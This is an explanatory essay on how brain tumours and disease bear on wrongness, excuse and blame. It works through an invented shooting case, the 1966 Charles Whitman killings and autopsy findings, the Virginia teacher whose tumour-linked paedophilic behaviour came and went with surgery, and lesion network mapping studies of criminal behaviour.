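# Wrong acts and blameless agents: how brain tumours and disease bear on wrongness, responsibility and blame

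## What is the difference between a wrong act and a culpable person?

Moral philosophers distinguish wrong acts from culpable people. An act is wrong if morality forbids it, all things considered. A person is culpable, or blameworthy, if he or she deserves blame for what he or she did. The two judgements mostly go together in ordinary life, because most people who lie, steal or kill know what they are doing and could have held back. Brain disease or injury can separate them. A tumour or dementia, for example, may alter what a person feels, understands or can control. Someone in that state may do something atrocious, which means extremely bad in itself and in what it does to its victims, but describing the act this way leaves open whether the person is culpable.

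The discussion usually starts with Charles Whitman, who killed his mother, his wife and many strangers in Texas in 1966. After his death, doctors found a tumour in his brain. Some people conclude that he was not to blame, and others think the tumour is irrelevant. They disagree partly about what the tumour did, which is a medical question, and partly about what an excuse is. For the second question, an invented case is more useful than a real one, because nobody can dispute its facts.

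### One death, six versions

Suppose a man called Reed shoots his neighbour Cole, and Cole dies. The rest of the story can vary.

- **Malice.** Reed has hated Cole for years over a boundary wall and kills him to be rid of him.
- **Self-defence.** Cole comes at Reed with an axe. Reed has no way out, and he shoots.
- **The unloaded gun.** Reed empties his gun, checks the chamber and goes indoors for some oil. A visitor reloads it without telling him. Reed comes back, tests the trigger, and the shot goes through the hedge.
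- **The seizure.** Reed is carrying a loaded gun home when he has an epileptic seizure, the first of his life. His hand clenches on the trigger.
- **The delusion.** Reed is psychotic and certain that Cole is about to kill him. Cole is watering his beans.
- **The tumour.** Reed has a brain tumour, and it has brought on rages of a kind he never had before. In one of them he shoots Cole. He knows that this is Cole, that the shot will kill him and that killing is wrong.

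Four questions apply to every version: was there a harm, was there an act, was the act wrong, and is Reed culpable? Asking them in this order avoids unnecessary work, because the question of wrongness does not arise if there was no act.

| Version | Harm? | Act? | Wrong? | Reed culpable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-defence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The unloaded gun | Yes | Yes | In dispute | No |
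| The seizure | Yes | No | Does not arise | No |
| The delusion | Yes | Yes | In dispute | No, on most views, if the delusion was total |
| The tumour | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most views | In dispute |

The harm never changes. Reed shot Cole, and Cole died, so Reed is causally responsible for the death. This is a thin sense of responsibility, in which a hurricane can be to blame for wrecking a harbour or a cat for breaking a vase, to use two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014). Moral responsibility requires more. A person is morally responsible for an act when they are related to it in a way that can make praise, blame or a demand for an answer apt. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but whether he is morally responsible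 for it is still open.

Reed does not act in the seizure version. His hand moves much as it would if another person had squeezed it. Bodily movement without control by the will is called automatism. The philosopher Erin Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, treats the plea "He was pushed" in the same way, as showing that the person did not really act. Other cases are less clear. J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), asked whether sneezing is an action, and he was sceptical of the idea that acting comes down to moving parts of one's body. He also asked how anyone decides on the correct name for "the" action that somebody did. That question matters in the unloaded gun version. Reed acted there, and "he killed Cole" is a true description of what he did, but it leaves out nearly everything a fair person would want to know, including that what he did on purpose was to test a trigger.

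The "no" for the seizure assumes that it was Reed's first. If he had already had a dozen, thrown away his tablets and kept carrying a loaded gun past Cole's garden, he would have been just as helpless at the moment of the shot, but many people would blame him for the death. Philosophers call this tracing: they hold someone responsible for a later event because of an earlier choice that led to it. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Reed's responsibility would be derivative, because he met the conditions for it at some suitable earlier time and not when the gun went off. Tracing would also make Reed responsible if he had never looked in the chamber.

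Killing in self-defence is the clearest case of an act that isn't wrong, though a strict pacifist would disagree. The unloaded gun is harder, because philosophers differ about what wrongness depends on. If it depends on what an act in fact does to people, Reed did something wrong but was not at fault. If it depends on what the agent had good reason to believe, he did nothing wrong, since a man may pull the trigger of a gun he has just emptied. People disagree about the delusion for a different reason. Reed believes, as in the self-defence version, that there is a killer at the fence and no time left. But he has no good reason to believe this, so a philosopher who goes by reasonable belief can still call the killing wrong. To deny that it was wrong, one would have to hold that wrongness depends on whatever the agent sincerely believes, or that someone so ill is not subject to moral demands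 at all.

While he had the tumour, Reed meant to kill a man who had done nothing to deserve it, and most people will want to call that wrong without further discussion. But some philosophers think that a person with a full excuse did not really do wrong. Others appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people are obliged to do only what they are able to do, and ask whether Reed was able to stop.

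### Justification, excuse and exemption

A friend defending Reed would say quite different things in the different versions of the case, and Austin supplied the basic distinction. Someone accused of doing something bad may admit that he did it but argue that it was right, sensible, or at least permissible in the circumstances. This is a justification, a defence showing that the act was not wrong. In Austin's words, "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad". Or he may admit that the act was bad but argue that it is unfair to say baldly that he did it, for example because somebody nudged him, it was partly an accident, or he was really doing something else. This is an excuse, a defence showing that the agent is not to blame, or is less to blame. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification and "there was a wasp" is an excuse.

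Self-defence is a justification, and Reed's ignorance about the gun is an excuse. If asked, Reed will offer a justification, because his delusion makes him believe Cole was about to kill him. Only people who know about the beans can offer an excuse on his behalf.

Austin did not think the border between excuse and justification was always clear, and he gave provocation as a hard case. A man who pleads provocation may mean that the other person roused a violent passion in him, so that he was not quite acting of his own accord, which would be an excuse. Or he may mean that after such an injury he was entitled to hit back, which would be a justification. Austin thought it was really uncertain which of these people mean. Marcia Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, remarks that excuses and justifications resemble each other far more than either resembles diplomatic immunity, since both clear the person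 of blame and immunity does not. She adds that philosophers and lawyers have had trouble agreeing on how the two differ.

Excuses can also be partial. Austin observed that few of them get anybody out of trouble altogether, and someone who has broken another person's dish may have no better defence than clumsiness. Kelly makes degrees of excuse central to her account. A wife who murders her husband out of greed seems more to blame than a battered wife who murders hers, and a thief who needs money for a sick child seems less to blame than one who wants video games. The last column of the table is therefore crude, since a tumour might greatly reduce Reed's culpability without eliminating it.

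P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* considers the same question from the injured person's point of view. If someone treads on my hand, Strawson wrote, the pain may be just as sharp whether he was trying to help me or wanted to injure me, but I will resent him for malice in a way I would not for an accident. Strawson called resentment a reactive attitude, along with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. These attitudes are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show one another. He then sorted the pleas that make resentment fade into two kinds.

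Someone who accepts a plea such as "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realised" or "He was pushed" stops resenting the particular injury, but still regards the agent as a person who owes others goodwill and can answer for it. Pleas such as "He wasn't himself", "He's only a child" or "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part" instead change how one sees the agent, either as he was at the time of the act or as he always is. In the extreme, accepting one means adopting what Strawson called the objective attitude, which is to see the other as somebody to manage, treat, train or simply avoid. Strawson wrote that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". One can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love for such a person, but not resentment or gratitude.

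Strawson's kinds do not line up with Austin's. Strawson put "It was the only way" next to "He didn't mean to", although the former is usually a justification, because in both cases the agent's attitude towards the victim was all that anyone could ask. The philosopher Gary Watson later gave the labels that have stuck. Pleas like "He didn't mean to" are excuses. Pleas like "He's only a child" are exemptions: grounds for not holding someone to moral demands at all, for a time or for good. (Kelly reads Strawson, and R. Jay Wallace after him, as thinking that the wrong in an excused act is only apparent, and she disagrees.)

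Murphy and Washington (2022), in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, argue that a psychiatric diagnosis alone does not exempt someone, although Strawson's list of exempt people includes "a hopeless schizophrenic". An impairment may be slight or severe, and it may pass, as a depressive episode does. It may also be local, as when a person with a single fixed delusion reasons quite well from a premise that nobody else would accept. In the delusion version, Reed might keep his promises, pay his bills and feel ashamed of forgetting a birthday, and be unable to respond to reasons only when they concern Cole. Murphy and Washington also describe an example from Benjamin Kozuch and Michael McKenna, in which Jane's anxiety disorder overwhelms her until she says something cruel to a colleague. Kozuch and McKenna think that she has an excuse if she could not help it, but that because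 she is still a moral agent she ought to apologise once she has recovered, which nobody would expect of an infant.

The tumour version fits neither kind of plea comfortably. The ordinary excuses do not apply, because Reed meant to do it, realised what he was doing and was not pushed. It also seems wrong to exempt him as we would an infant, because on every other day he understands and meets the demands that people make of one another. The nearest of Strawson's phrases is "He wasn't himself". Strawson grouped it with pleas of great strain and post-hypnotic suggestion, called it logically comic but worth taking seriously, and said that people will not resent the man he is for "the action done by the man he is not". He then moved on, because he thought these cases far less important than those of the child or the deranged, but anyone interested in brain tumours has to examine them more closely.

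### Attributability and accountability

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous, and one of its meanings concerns what an act, such as a killing, reveals about the person who did it. In 1996 Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate that led to the distinction. Susan Wolf had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever flows from their "real self", roughly the values and desires they stand behind. She objected that a real self may itself be the product of a traumatic childhood, in which case tracing a person's cruelty to it is a superficial judgement. Watson replied that the judgement is deep because it concerns what someone stands for, but he agreed that it is not the whole of responsibility.

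Attributability is the sense of responsibility in which an act expresses the agent's own character or values. Accountability is the sense in which the agent may fairly be blamed or punished. Neil Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* reports Watson's view that accountability depends on whether it would be fair to apply sanctions. The two questions have separate answers because fairness bears on whether to punish someone for an act, but not on whether the act expresses his values. Watson's example is a person whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly hard to acquire any respect for the standards others apply to him. His cruelty expresses his own character, but others may still have reason to go easier on him.

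Reed is responsible in both senses in the malice version and in neither in the seizure version. In the tumour version, both are open to argument. If the rage had no source in his life, the killing shows no more about his values than a fever would. The act is then hardly attributable to him, so he is hardly accountable for it either. But if the tumour weakened whatever had kept an old grudge of his in check, the act does express something of him. The remaining question is whether it would be fair to hold him to a standard that he could no longer easily meet.

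David Shoemaker argues for a third sense of responsibility, answerability, which is being open to the demand "Why did you do that?", where the questioner wants a justification and not just an explanation. Angela Smith (2012) replied in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She points out that nobody can sensibly ask a man to justify his height or his heartbeat, so he is not responsible for them. Shoemaker's counterexample is a mother who judges her serial-killer son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. He says her love reflects on who she is, although she has no reasons to give for it. Smith thinks the mother does have reasons, in the history she shares with her son, since a mother who had given him up at birth would presumably not feel this love. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement rationally.

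In Reed's case, the question is what he could say if Cole's family asked him why he did it. After the seizure, he could only describe what happened to his hand. Under the delusion, he would give reasons, though terrible ones. In the tumour version, he might say "I don't know, it came over me", or he might say that Cole had it coming because of the wall. Only the second answer gives a reason the family could dispute. Smith does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias, so under her single test, having an ugly attitude does not automatically make someone responsible for it.

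### What blame is

A culpable person deserves blame, but philosophers disagree about what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on blame classifies their answers. Suppose Cole had a wife. On one account, she blames Reed if she judges, for example, that he showed ill will or, in Michael Zimmerman's image, that there is now a debit in his moral ledger. But a partner in crime could make the same judgement and admire him for it. On Wallace's account, she must also feel something, such as resentment or indignation. George Sher objects that people blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything. A defender of Wallace can reply that these people judge Nero blameworthy but don't blame him.

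On T. M. Scanlon's account, Cole's wife blames Reed by judging that what he did damaged the relations between them, and by revising her intentions and attitudes towards him to match. Wallace complained that this "leaves the blame out of blame". Other philosophers define blame by its purpose, such as protesting or sending a message to the wrongdoer. They then have to explain the large amount of blame that people never voice.

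The choice affects Reed's case because the facts that make a judgement fitting may not make a rebuke fitting, and it is easier to show that someone acted from ill will than that he deserves to suffer for it. Showing that someone is culpable also doesn't settle who may blame him. Most philosophers think that a hypocrite is badly placed to reproach even the guilty, but the hypocrite's fault does not clear Reed.

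People use the phrase "blame without culpability" for two things that have little to do with each other. Sometimes it means blaming a person who does not deserve it. Cole's widow may understand perfectly well that Reed had a seizure and hate him regardless. Hanna Pickard has pointed out that people can blame others while knowing that they are not really blameworthy, and if so, the widow is making no mistake of fact about Reed. Her blame is misplaced, however easy it is to understand. (Murphy and Washington discuss a proposal that runs the opposite way, in which clinicians hold patients responsible for what they do without blaming them.)

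The phrase can also stand for the philosophical claim that some kind of blame is apt even where there was no fault. A related but more modest idea is what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the special regret of someone whose own conduct caused harm, even without fault. Few people would think well of Reed if he felt no more about the reloaded gun than a bystander would. A bolder version of the claim concerns what others may feel towards the agent. Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Talbert have made suggestions along these lines about people who blamelessly acquire bad values. There may be a simple kind of resentment that represents someone only as a wrongdoer who showed ill will, and that can fit a person whom it would be unfair to punish. If that is right, Cole's widow might aptly resent the man with the tumour, provided the ill will was his. Gideon Rosen's account excludes this. On his view,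 resentment includes the thought that the other person deserves to suffer, and he thinks it unfair to direct that thought at anyone who lacked the capacity to recognise and respond to the reasons against what they did.

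## What is known about Charles Whitman's tumour and his killings?

Unlike Reed's story, whose facts we can make up, Charles Whitman's is real. He left letters, and a psychiatrist, a pathologist and a governor's commission all wrote about him, but it is still uncertain what effect his tumour had on him.

In the summer of 1966 Whitman was 25, a former Marine studying architectural engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. His wife Kathy taught biology and had a summer job as a telephone operator. That spring his mother had left his father, who had beaten her for years, and moved from Florida to Austin with Whitman's help.

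### From the clinic to the tower

On 29 March 1966 Whitman spent about two hours with Maurice Heatly, a psychiatrist at the university's health centre. Heatly wrote that Whitman seemed to be "oozing with hostility" and admitted to overwhelming periods of hostility with very little provocation. Whitman said that he had hit his wife twice and was afraid of becoming like his father. He also felt that "he didn't seem to be himself", almost the same words as the plea that Strawson noted and then set aside. When Heatly asked what these experiences were like, Whitman's answers were mostly vague, apart from a vivid remark that he was thinking about "going up on the tower with a deer rifle" and shooting people. Heatly asked him to come back, but he never did. Tower History, a website about the case, has a copy of Heatly's report from the files of the university's security chief.

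After the killings, Heatly told reporters that students at the clinic often mentioned the tower when they talked of doing something desperate. He also said that Whitman had "no psychosis symptoms at all", according to KFF Health News' *Gun Violence And Mental Health Laws, 50 Years After Texas Tower Sniper*. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, as in delusions or hallucinations. By then, Heatly had reason to defend his own judgement.

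At 6.45 pm on Sunday 31 July, Whitman began typing a letter, which Anna Langman transcribed in *Charles Whitman's Notes and Letters* (2026). He wrote that he did not really understand himself, and that lately, he couldn't recall since when, he had been "a victim of many unusual and irrational thoughts". He said these thoughts kept coming back, and that it took tremendous effort to concentrate on anything useful. He mentioned the stress he had felt when his parents separated in March, and his one session with a doctor, whom he had tried to tell about his fear of "overwhelming violent impulses". He also reported "tremendous headaches", and said he had taken two large bottles of Excedrin, a painkiller, in three months. He asked for an autopsy to see if he had "any visible physical disorder".

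He then wrote that he had decided "after much thought" to kill his wife that night. He said he loved her dearly and could not pinpoint any specific reason for doing it, but he went on to offer several. Perhaps it was selfishness, he wrote, or perhaps he wanted to spare her the embarrassment his actions would cause. His main reason was that he no longer thought the world worth living in, was prepared to die, and did not want to leave her to suffer alone in it. He added, in the past tense, that similar reasons had provoked him to take his mother's life, although he did not kill her until more than five hours later.

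Two friends then dropped in. Whitman put the letter aside, talked with them for a few hours and fetched Kathy from work. At about half past midnight he killed his mother in her flat and left a handwritten note there. He wrote that he was "very upset over having done it", that he had relieved her of her suffering, and that his hatred of his father was "beyond description". He went home and stabbed Kathy as she slept. He then added to the typed letter by hand "friends interrupted", the time, 3 a.m., and "Both Dead". He asked that any insurance money left after his debts go to a mental health foundation, because research might, he wrote, prevent "further tragedies of this type". He also had a typed sheet of maxims for daily use, including "CONTROL your anger", and with it he left a last line, "These thoughts are too much for me." He did not mention the tower in any of these papers.

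That morning he rang Kathy's employer to say that she was ill, and later rang his mother's employer to say the same. He hired a trolley, cashed bad cheques, and bought a carbine and a shotgun. He told the shop that the carbine was for hunting wild hogs, and he sawed down the shotgun. At the university he wore overalls and told a guard that he was delivering equipment. He took seven guns and more than 700 rounds up the tower and killed three people inside. At 11.48 he began firing from the observation deck, and he continued for 96 minutes until two policemen reached him and shot him dead.

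Published figures for the dead range from 13 to 17, mostly because writers differ over whom to count. Twelve people died that day of wounds from the tower shooting, and Karen Griffith, a schoolgirl, died a week later. The first person Whitman shot from the deck was eight months pregnant and lost the child. David Gunby died in 2001 of kidney damage from the shooting. These 15 deaths and those of Whitman's mother and wife make 17, the figure in the Austin History Center's *Looking Back* (2016). A photograph label of August 1966, listed in the Austin History Center's *UT Tower Shootings Resources*, identifies Griffith as the sixteenth victim, so whoever wrote it was already counting the unborn child. Later writers who give 16 have usually left out either the child or Gunby.

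### The autopsy and the governor's commission

Coleman de Chenar, a neuropathologist at Austin State Hospital, carried out the autopsy in a funeral home on 2 August. The conditions were bad because a shotgun blast to the head had killed Whitman and the undertakers had already embalmed the body, which delayed the tests for drugs. De Chenar found a pecan-sized tumour, about 2 by 1.5 by 1 centimetres. He took it for an astrocytoma, a tumour of the brain's supporting cells, with a little dead tissue in it. He wrote in his report, which is among the documents on SchoolShooters.info's *Charles Whitman*, that the tumour had "no correlation with psychosis".

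That remark concerns only psychosis, so it does not rule out the tumour as a cause, though people have read it that way. Someone may become quicker to anger, or care less about other people, without losing touch with reality. Heatly also saw no psychosis in Whitman, but he did see a man full of hostility who felt that something was happening to him.

Governor John Connally commissioned a study to find an explanation. More than 30 experts, including psychiatrists, neurosurgeons and pathologists, took part and reported on 8 September. The pathologists re-examined de Chenar's tissue samples, found widespread dead tissue with tumour cells lined up around it, and reclassified the tumour as a glioblastoma, a fast-growing and highly malignant brain cancer. Kenneth Earle of the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology said it would have killed Whitman within a year without treatment, according to the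 university's student newspaper, The Daily Texan (1966).

The commission wrote that the relationship between the tumour and Whitman's actions on his last day "cannot be established with clarity", but also that the tumour "conceivably could have contributed to his inability to control his emotions and actions". People who cite the commission often give only one of these findings. The two are consistent, because the commission thought a contribution possible and could not show that there had been one. The second finding, however, is worded as if Whitman was unable to control himself, and leaves open only whether the tumour contributed. Nobody had tested his self-control, and the commission could not even make a formal psychiatric diagnosis, because it had no recent evaluation.

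The specialists also differed in their views. The "conceivably" sentence came from the psychiatrists, while the neurologists and neuropathologists wrote that existing knowledge of the brain was not enough for them to explain Whitman's actions. According to a later article in The Daily Texan, the pathology experts found "no evidence" that he had "a clinical neurological abnormality", or that the tumour had interrupted pathways in a way that would produce detectable signs. The writer Julija Šukys, who read a long medical report on the case in the archives, says it considers the neurological explanations but ultimately rejects them.

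### Where the tumour was

De Chenar placed the tumour above the red nucleus, a part of the midbrain concerned with movement, and in the white matter below the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. This area is close to the centre of the head. Most people who have heard of the case have heard that the tumour pressed on Whitman's amygdala, a small structure involved in fear and aggression. There is an amygdala in each temporal lobe, further forward and further out than the location De Chenar gave.

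The amygdala appears in later accounts of the tumour, but not in the commission's findings as the student newspaper quoted them. An anniversary article in The Daily Texan describes the tumour as "nestled" between the thalamus, hypothalamus and amygdala, and one of the scientists it interviewed spoke of a tumour in the temporal lobe. *Forensic neuropathology* (Matschke, 2026), a review for specialists, describes a tumour of the midbrain and diencephalon, the region that includes the thalamus. That location fits de Chenar's description, but the review's claim that the tumour was compressing the amygdala goes beyond it.

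The popular version is possible, because a glioblastoma usually spreads into the tissue around the visible lump and presses on nearby parts of the brain as it grows. But it is an inference, and it has probably lasted because it places the damage in the part of the brain that people associate with rage. Nobody can check it now, because Whitman's brain has disappeared. Some news outlets reported that it was among specimens that university employees threw out in 2002.

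### Rival explanations and later verdicts

The commission did not treat the tumour as the main explanation. Its members described a man under growing stress "from which he felt he could not escape", isolated for years, deeply dissatisfied with himself, and prone at times to impulsive action and loss of control. They stressed his hostility towards his family, especially his father. They reported that his father once made him play the piano for guests as a boy and, when he stumbled, threw a Coke bottle that hit him on the side of the head. Stuart Brown, a psychiatrist on the commission, later gave weight to the father's violence and to the lack of free play in Whitman's childhood, a subject in which Brown specialised.

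Whitman took amphetamines to keep up with his academic deadlines. The commission thought the drugs had made his thinking less clear at those times, but found "no evidence of acute or chronic drug toxicity" on the day of the killings. That finding is less reliable because his body had been embalmed. KFF Health News notes that public interest in the drugs faded as soon as the tumour became known.

The commission also considered military training, and proposed that people the forces had trained to kill should go through some kind of re-learning. Whitman had a sharpshooter's badge, but he had served in Cuba and North Carolina, and his father had taught him to shoot long before the Marines did. Training helps to explain his ability to hit a man 500 yards away much more than his desire to do so.

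Gary Lavergne, whose *A Sniper in the Tower* (1997) is the standard book on the case, wrote that over thirty years "nearly all" of the physicians and criminologists familiar with it had pronounced the tumour "innocent". This was his impression of expert opinion, not a survey. Matschke more cautiously reports that most of the experts involved stressed that nobody could establish a relationship between the tumour and the killings. Lavergne has since doubted whether there was a tumour at all, because two doctors he met did not believe there was. But de Chenar saw the tumour, and the commission's pathologists examined the tissue and disagreed only about what kind of tumour it was.

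Specialists who have commented since then disagree less than the headlines suggest. Michael Koenigs, an expert on brain lesions, told the student newspaper that the tumour was unlikely to have set off "some type of psychotic rage" but could have made Whitman "a bit more aggressive or a bit less empathetic". N. Bradley Keele, who studies the amygdala, pointed to the abusive home and the assaults on Kathy, and suspected that the tumour was "little more than 'circumstantial'". The pathologist Elizabeth Burton told KFF Health News that such tumours can change a person's thinking and even personality. Koenigs assumed that the tumour pressed on the amygdala, and Keele that it was in the temporal lobe. If de Chenar recorded its position correctly, both had it somewhat wrong.

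### Cause, capacity, excuse and wrongness

Whether Whitman's tumour contributed to the killings is a separate question from whether it impaired some capacity he needed in order to hold back. Neither answer directly establishes whether he had an excuse or whether the killings were wrong. Popular accounts tend to skip these steps, concluding that he wasn't at fault because he had a tumour, or that he was because he planned the killings.

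The best evidence that the tumour contributed comes from Whitman himself. He reported a change in his mind and suspected a physical disorder before anyone had looked for one, and he did have one. But he also linked his distress to March, when his parents separated, and a tumour can cause headaches without affecting judgement. Signs of violence also go back further. In 1962 he told a fellow student that a person could hold off an army from the top of the tower, and his court-martial convictions in 1963 included threatening another Marine over a loan. The tumour was probably not there then, although some glioblastomas do develop from slower growths. The commission's word "conceivably" seems about right for the tumour as one cause among several, but the evidence does not support calling it *the* cause.

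Lavergne told The Daily Texan that Whitman had spent two days making one decision after another, in the right order, to reach his goal. If a tumour took control of him, Lavergne asks, when did this "seizure" start? This is a good argument against automatism. Unlike Reed, whose hand clenched on the trigger, Whitman acted and knew what he was doing. He lied to employers, a shop assistant and a guard, presumably because he knew that people would stop him if they found out. The argument is much weaker as evidence of self-control, because people can plan carefully to act on an urge they cannot get rid of, and carrying out a plan well does not show that they could have dropped it.

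Whitman's letters are mixed evidence of whether he could control himself. He described himself as "fighting my mental turmoil alone, and seemingly to no avail", which sounds like a man losing control. Yet he had been thinking about the tower since at least March and had held off for four months. On the last evening, with the letter half typed, he talked with friends for hours, so he could still wait, at least while other people were in the room. If Koenigs is right that Whitman had become slightly more aggressive and less empathetic, those changes would have made it harder for him to hold back, but far from impossible.

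The letters give stronger grounds for doubting another capacity, appreciation, which means grasping the moral weight of an act beyond knowing that it is forbidden. Whitman wrote that he loved Kathy and did not want her to suffer alone, and he treated these as reasons to stab her. His reasoning had gone badly wrong. Depression could have caused this, and so could self-deception in someone who had already made up his mind. We can't tell from the wording of the letters which it was, let alone whether a tumour caused it.

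Even if the tumour did impair Whitman, whether he had an excuse depends on how much of a capacity a person must lose before blame is out of place, and the documents in the case cannot settle that. They do bear on tracing, because they show that he knew about his violent impulses, told a psychiatrist and did not go back. If he was to blame for not going back in April, he may bear some blame for the killings in August on that basis, but this is only a weak case against him.

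Heatly had heard about the tower too, and he let Whitman leave. Whitman had seen at least five doctors by then, according to Nautilus' *How Should Society Judge a Defendant with a Brain Tumor*, and none of them could have sent him for an MRI scan because the machines did not exist yet. An illness that distorts a person's judgement may also distort his view of whether he needs help.

An excuse might also apply more fully to some of the killings than to others, or only partly to all of them. Whitman did not ask to be excused. In the note beside his mother's body he wrote that if there was a God, "let him understand my actions and judge me accordingly", and an old list of advice to himself includes "don't be so ready with an excuse".

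Whitman offered something closer to a justification for two of the killings. He wrote that he had relieved his mother of her suffering and would spare Kathy from suffering alone. This justification fails on facts he supplied himself. His mother had left the man who beat her and, as he told his brother Pat that same night, "just wanted what she had worked for". He never suggested that either woman wished to die. He gave no reason for shooting strangers, who had done nothing to him.

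Whitman's killings were as wrong as they would have been if de Chenar and the commission had found a healthy brain, unless wrongness depends on what the killer was able to do. Some philosophers hold that it does, and on their view the medical findings could affect how wrong the killings were.

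## Can brain damage make a person commit a crime?

De Chenar found Whitman's tumour after Whitman had died, so nobody could remove it and see whether he changed. Surgeons in Virginia removed a tumour from a living offender and operated again when it grew back. His case gives stronger evidence than any other single case that brain damage can cause criminal behaviour.

The man was a 40-year-old schoolteacher who remembered no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. In 2000 he began collecting pornography, much of it showing children and adolescents. Then he made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him. He failed a rehabilitation programme for sexual addiction because he kept asking for sex. The day before his sentencing he walked into an emergency room with a headache, distraught and thinking of suicide. He propositioned nurses and talked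 of raping his landlady. A scan showed an egg-sized tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex. This region, on the underside of the frontal lobe just above the eye, helps people weigh rewards and hold back impulses.

His neurologists, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published the case in 2003 and also described it in CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*. After the operation the behaviour faded. The judge let him complete a Sexaholics Anonymous programme, and he eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the tumour partly grew back, and he started collecting pornography again. He had a second operation, and the urges subsided again.

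Calling the Virginia man's tumour a cause of his behaviour means claiming that he would not have behaved as he did without it. Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, call such a cause a difference-maker. A pathologist who finds a tumour during the autopsy of someone who did something terrible cannot find out what that person would have done with a healthy brain. The Virginia doctors saw the same man with the tumour, without it, with it again and without it again. His genes and childhood stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain the changes.

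A single remission would have been much weaker evidence. The man had just been arrested and convicted, was facing prison, and was about to have more treatment. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists medroxyprogesterone, a hormone drug that lowers sex drive, among his medicines. Any of these might have made him stop, but it is hard to see why they would all fail as the tumour grew back and then work again after another operation. He also had symptoms that nobody would invent as an excuse, including illegible handwriting, poor balance and incontinence.

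Some doubts remain because he was only one patient, his doctors knew when he had the tumour, and part of the evidence is his own account of his urges. When the tumour grew back, he returned to pornography, but there is no report that he approached a child again, so the on-off-on pattern is better evidence about the urges than about the crime. Burns thought it possible that the tumour had released urges the man already had, and the review article *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* raises the same possibility. Even then, the tumour would have caused the change in his behaviour, because he had apparently controlled such urges until it grew. But the behaviour would express more of the man himself, just as Reed's shooting of Cole would if his tumour had only released an old grudge.

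### Other patients

Acquired paedophilia is the medical term for sexual behaviour towards children that first appears after brain disease or injury. Scarpazza and colleagues reviewed 19 published cases. The patients had tumours, dementia, multiple sclerosis, Huntington's disease or head injuries, and one had undergone brain surgery for Parkinson's disease. The damage was in many parts of the brain. All 19 patients had lost control of their impulses more generally, and seven were hypersexual. Nine had an impaired ability to understand what was morally or socially wrong with their behaviour. Four, including the Virginia teacher, did not, and there was no information about the other six.

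Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, collected 64 cases, using looser criteria. All but one were men, and they were nearly 53 on average when the behaviour began, whereas paedophilia without a known neurological cause usually begins in adolescence or early adulthood. Of the 26 whose earlier sexual interests were reported, five had been attracted to children before the damage. Joyal argues that most of these patients became impulsive or hypersexual in general, rather than acquiring a new sexual preference. Abusing a child was one of several things they did, along with others such as shoplifting, overeating, obscene talk and sexual advances to adults. On this view, it is usually more accurate to say that the damage weakened a man's restraint than that it made him a paedophile.

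Many people lose restraint after brain damage and never abuse anybody, so something else must contribute. Scarpazza and colleagues borrow a philosophical account of causes, on which a short circuit can cause a house fire even if the fire also needed dry timber nearby, and even if a dropped cigarette could have burned the house down instead. The short circuit is one necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough. The researchers suggest that poor impulse control and poor social understanding play such a part in acquired paedophilia, and that neither would be enough alone. This explanation does not fit the four patients whose moral and social understanding was intact, one of whom is the best-documented case.

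### Mapping lesions to networks

Damage in many places can lead to similar behaviour, and lesion network mapping is an attempt to find out what those places have in common. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues developed the method in 2015. It rests on the assumption that lesions (localised areas of damaged tissue) in different places can cause the same symptom if they disturb the same network of cooperating regions. Researchers usually apply it in four steps.

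1. They trace each patient's lesion from a scan onto a standard atlas of the brain.
2. They take scans of healthy people at rest, often a thousand of them, and measure how closely activity at the site of the lesion rises and falls with activity everywhere else. The average is a map of the regions with which that site normally works.
3. They lay the maps for all the patients on top of one another and count how many lesions have a link to each point in the brain.
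4. They make the same kind of map for lesions that caused other symptoms, and look for links that are stronger in the first group.

Each map shows the connections that healthy brains usually have at the site of the patient's hole or tumour, not the patient's own connections.

Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method to crime in 2018. They found 17 published cases of people who had begun offending after a lesion. No region was damaged in all 17, but every lesion site was connected to the same network, which includes regions used in moral judgement, weighing outcomes and working out what others are thinking. Darby's team then found the same pattern in 23 cases where it was less certain that the lesion came before the crimes. The result depends partly on the type of scan, however. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions using maps from scans of people performing tasks rather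 than resting, and found weak overlap between the maps, at 29.4% or less.

Scarpazza and colleagues applied the first three steps, but not the fourth, to their 19 patients and placed 95% of the lesions in one network, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides. They had the original scans for only two patients and traced seven lesions from written descriptions. Four patients had a form of dementia with no clear-cut lesion, so the researchers used one general map of the disease for all four, which guaranteed that their results would match.

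Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues (2025) studied the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. According to Matschke's summary, they found damage to several of these bundles in 17 people with brain injuries and criminal behaviour, most notably to one on the right that joins the inner and lower frontal cortex to the front of the temporal lobe and the amygdala. The Virginia teacher's tumour lay near the frontal end of that bundle. Because lawyers increasingly use brain scans in court, Kletenik's team warned that scans alone are not enough to establish a cause.

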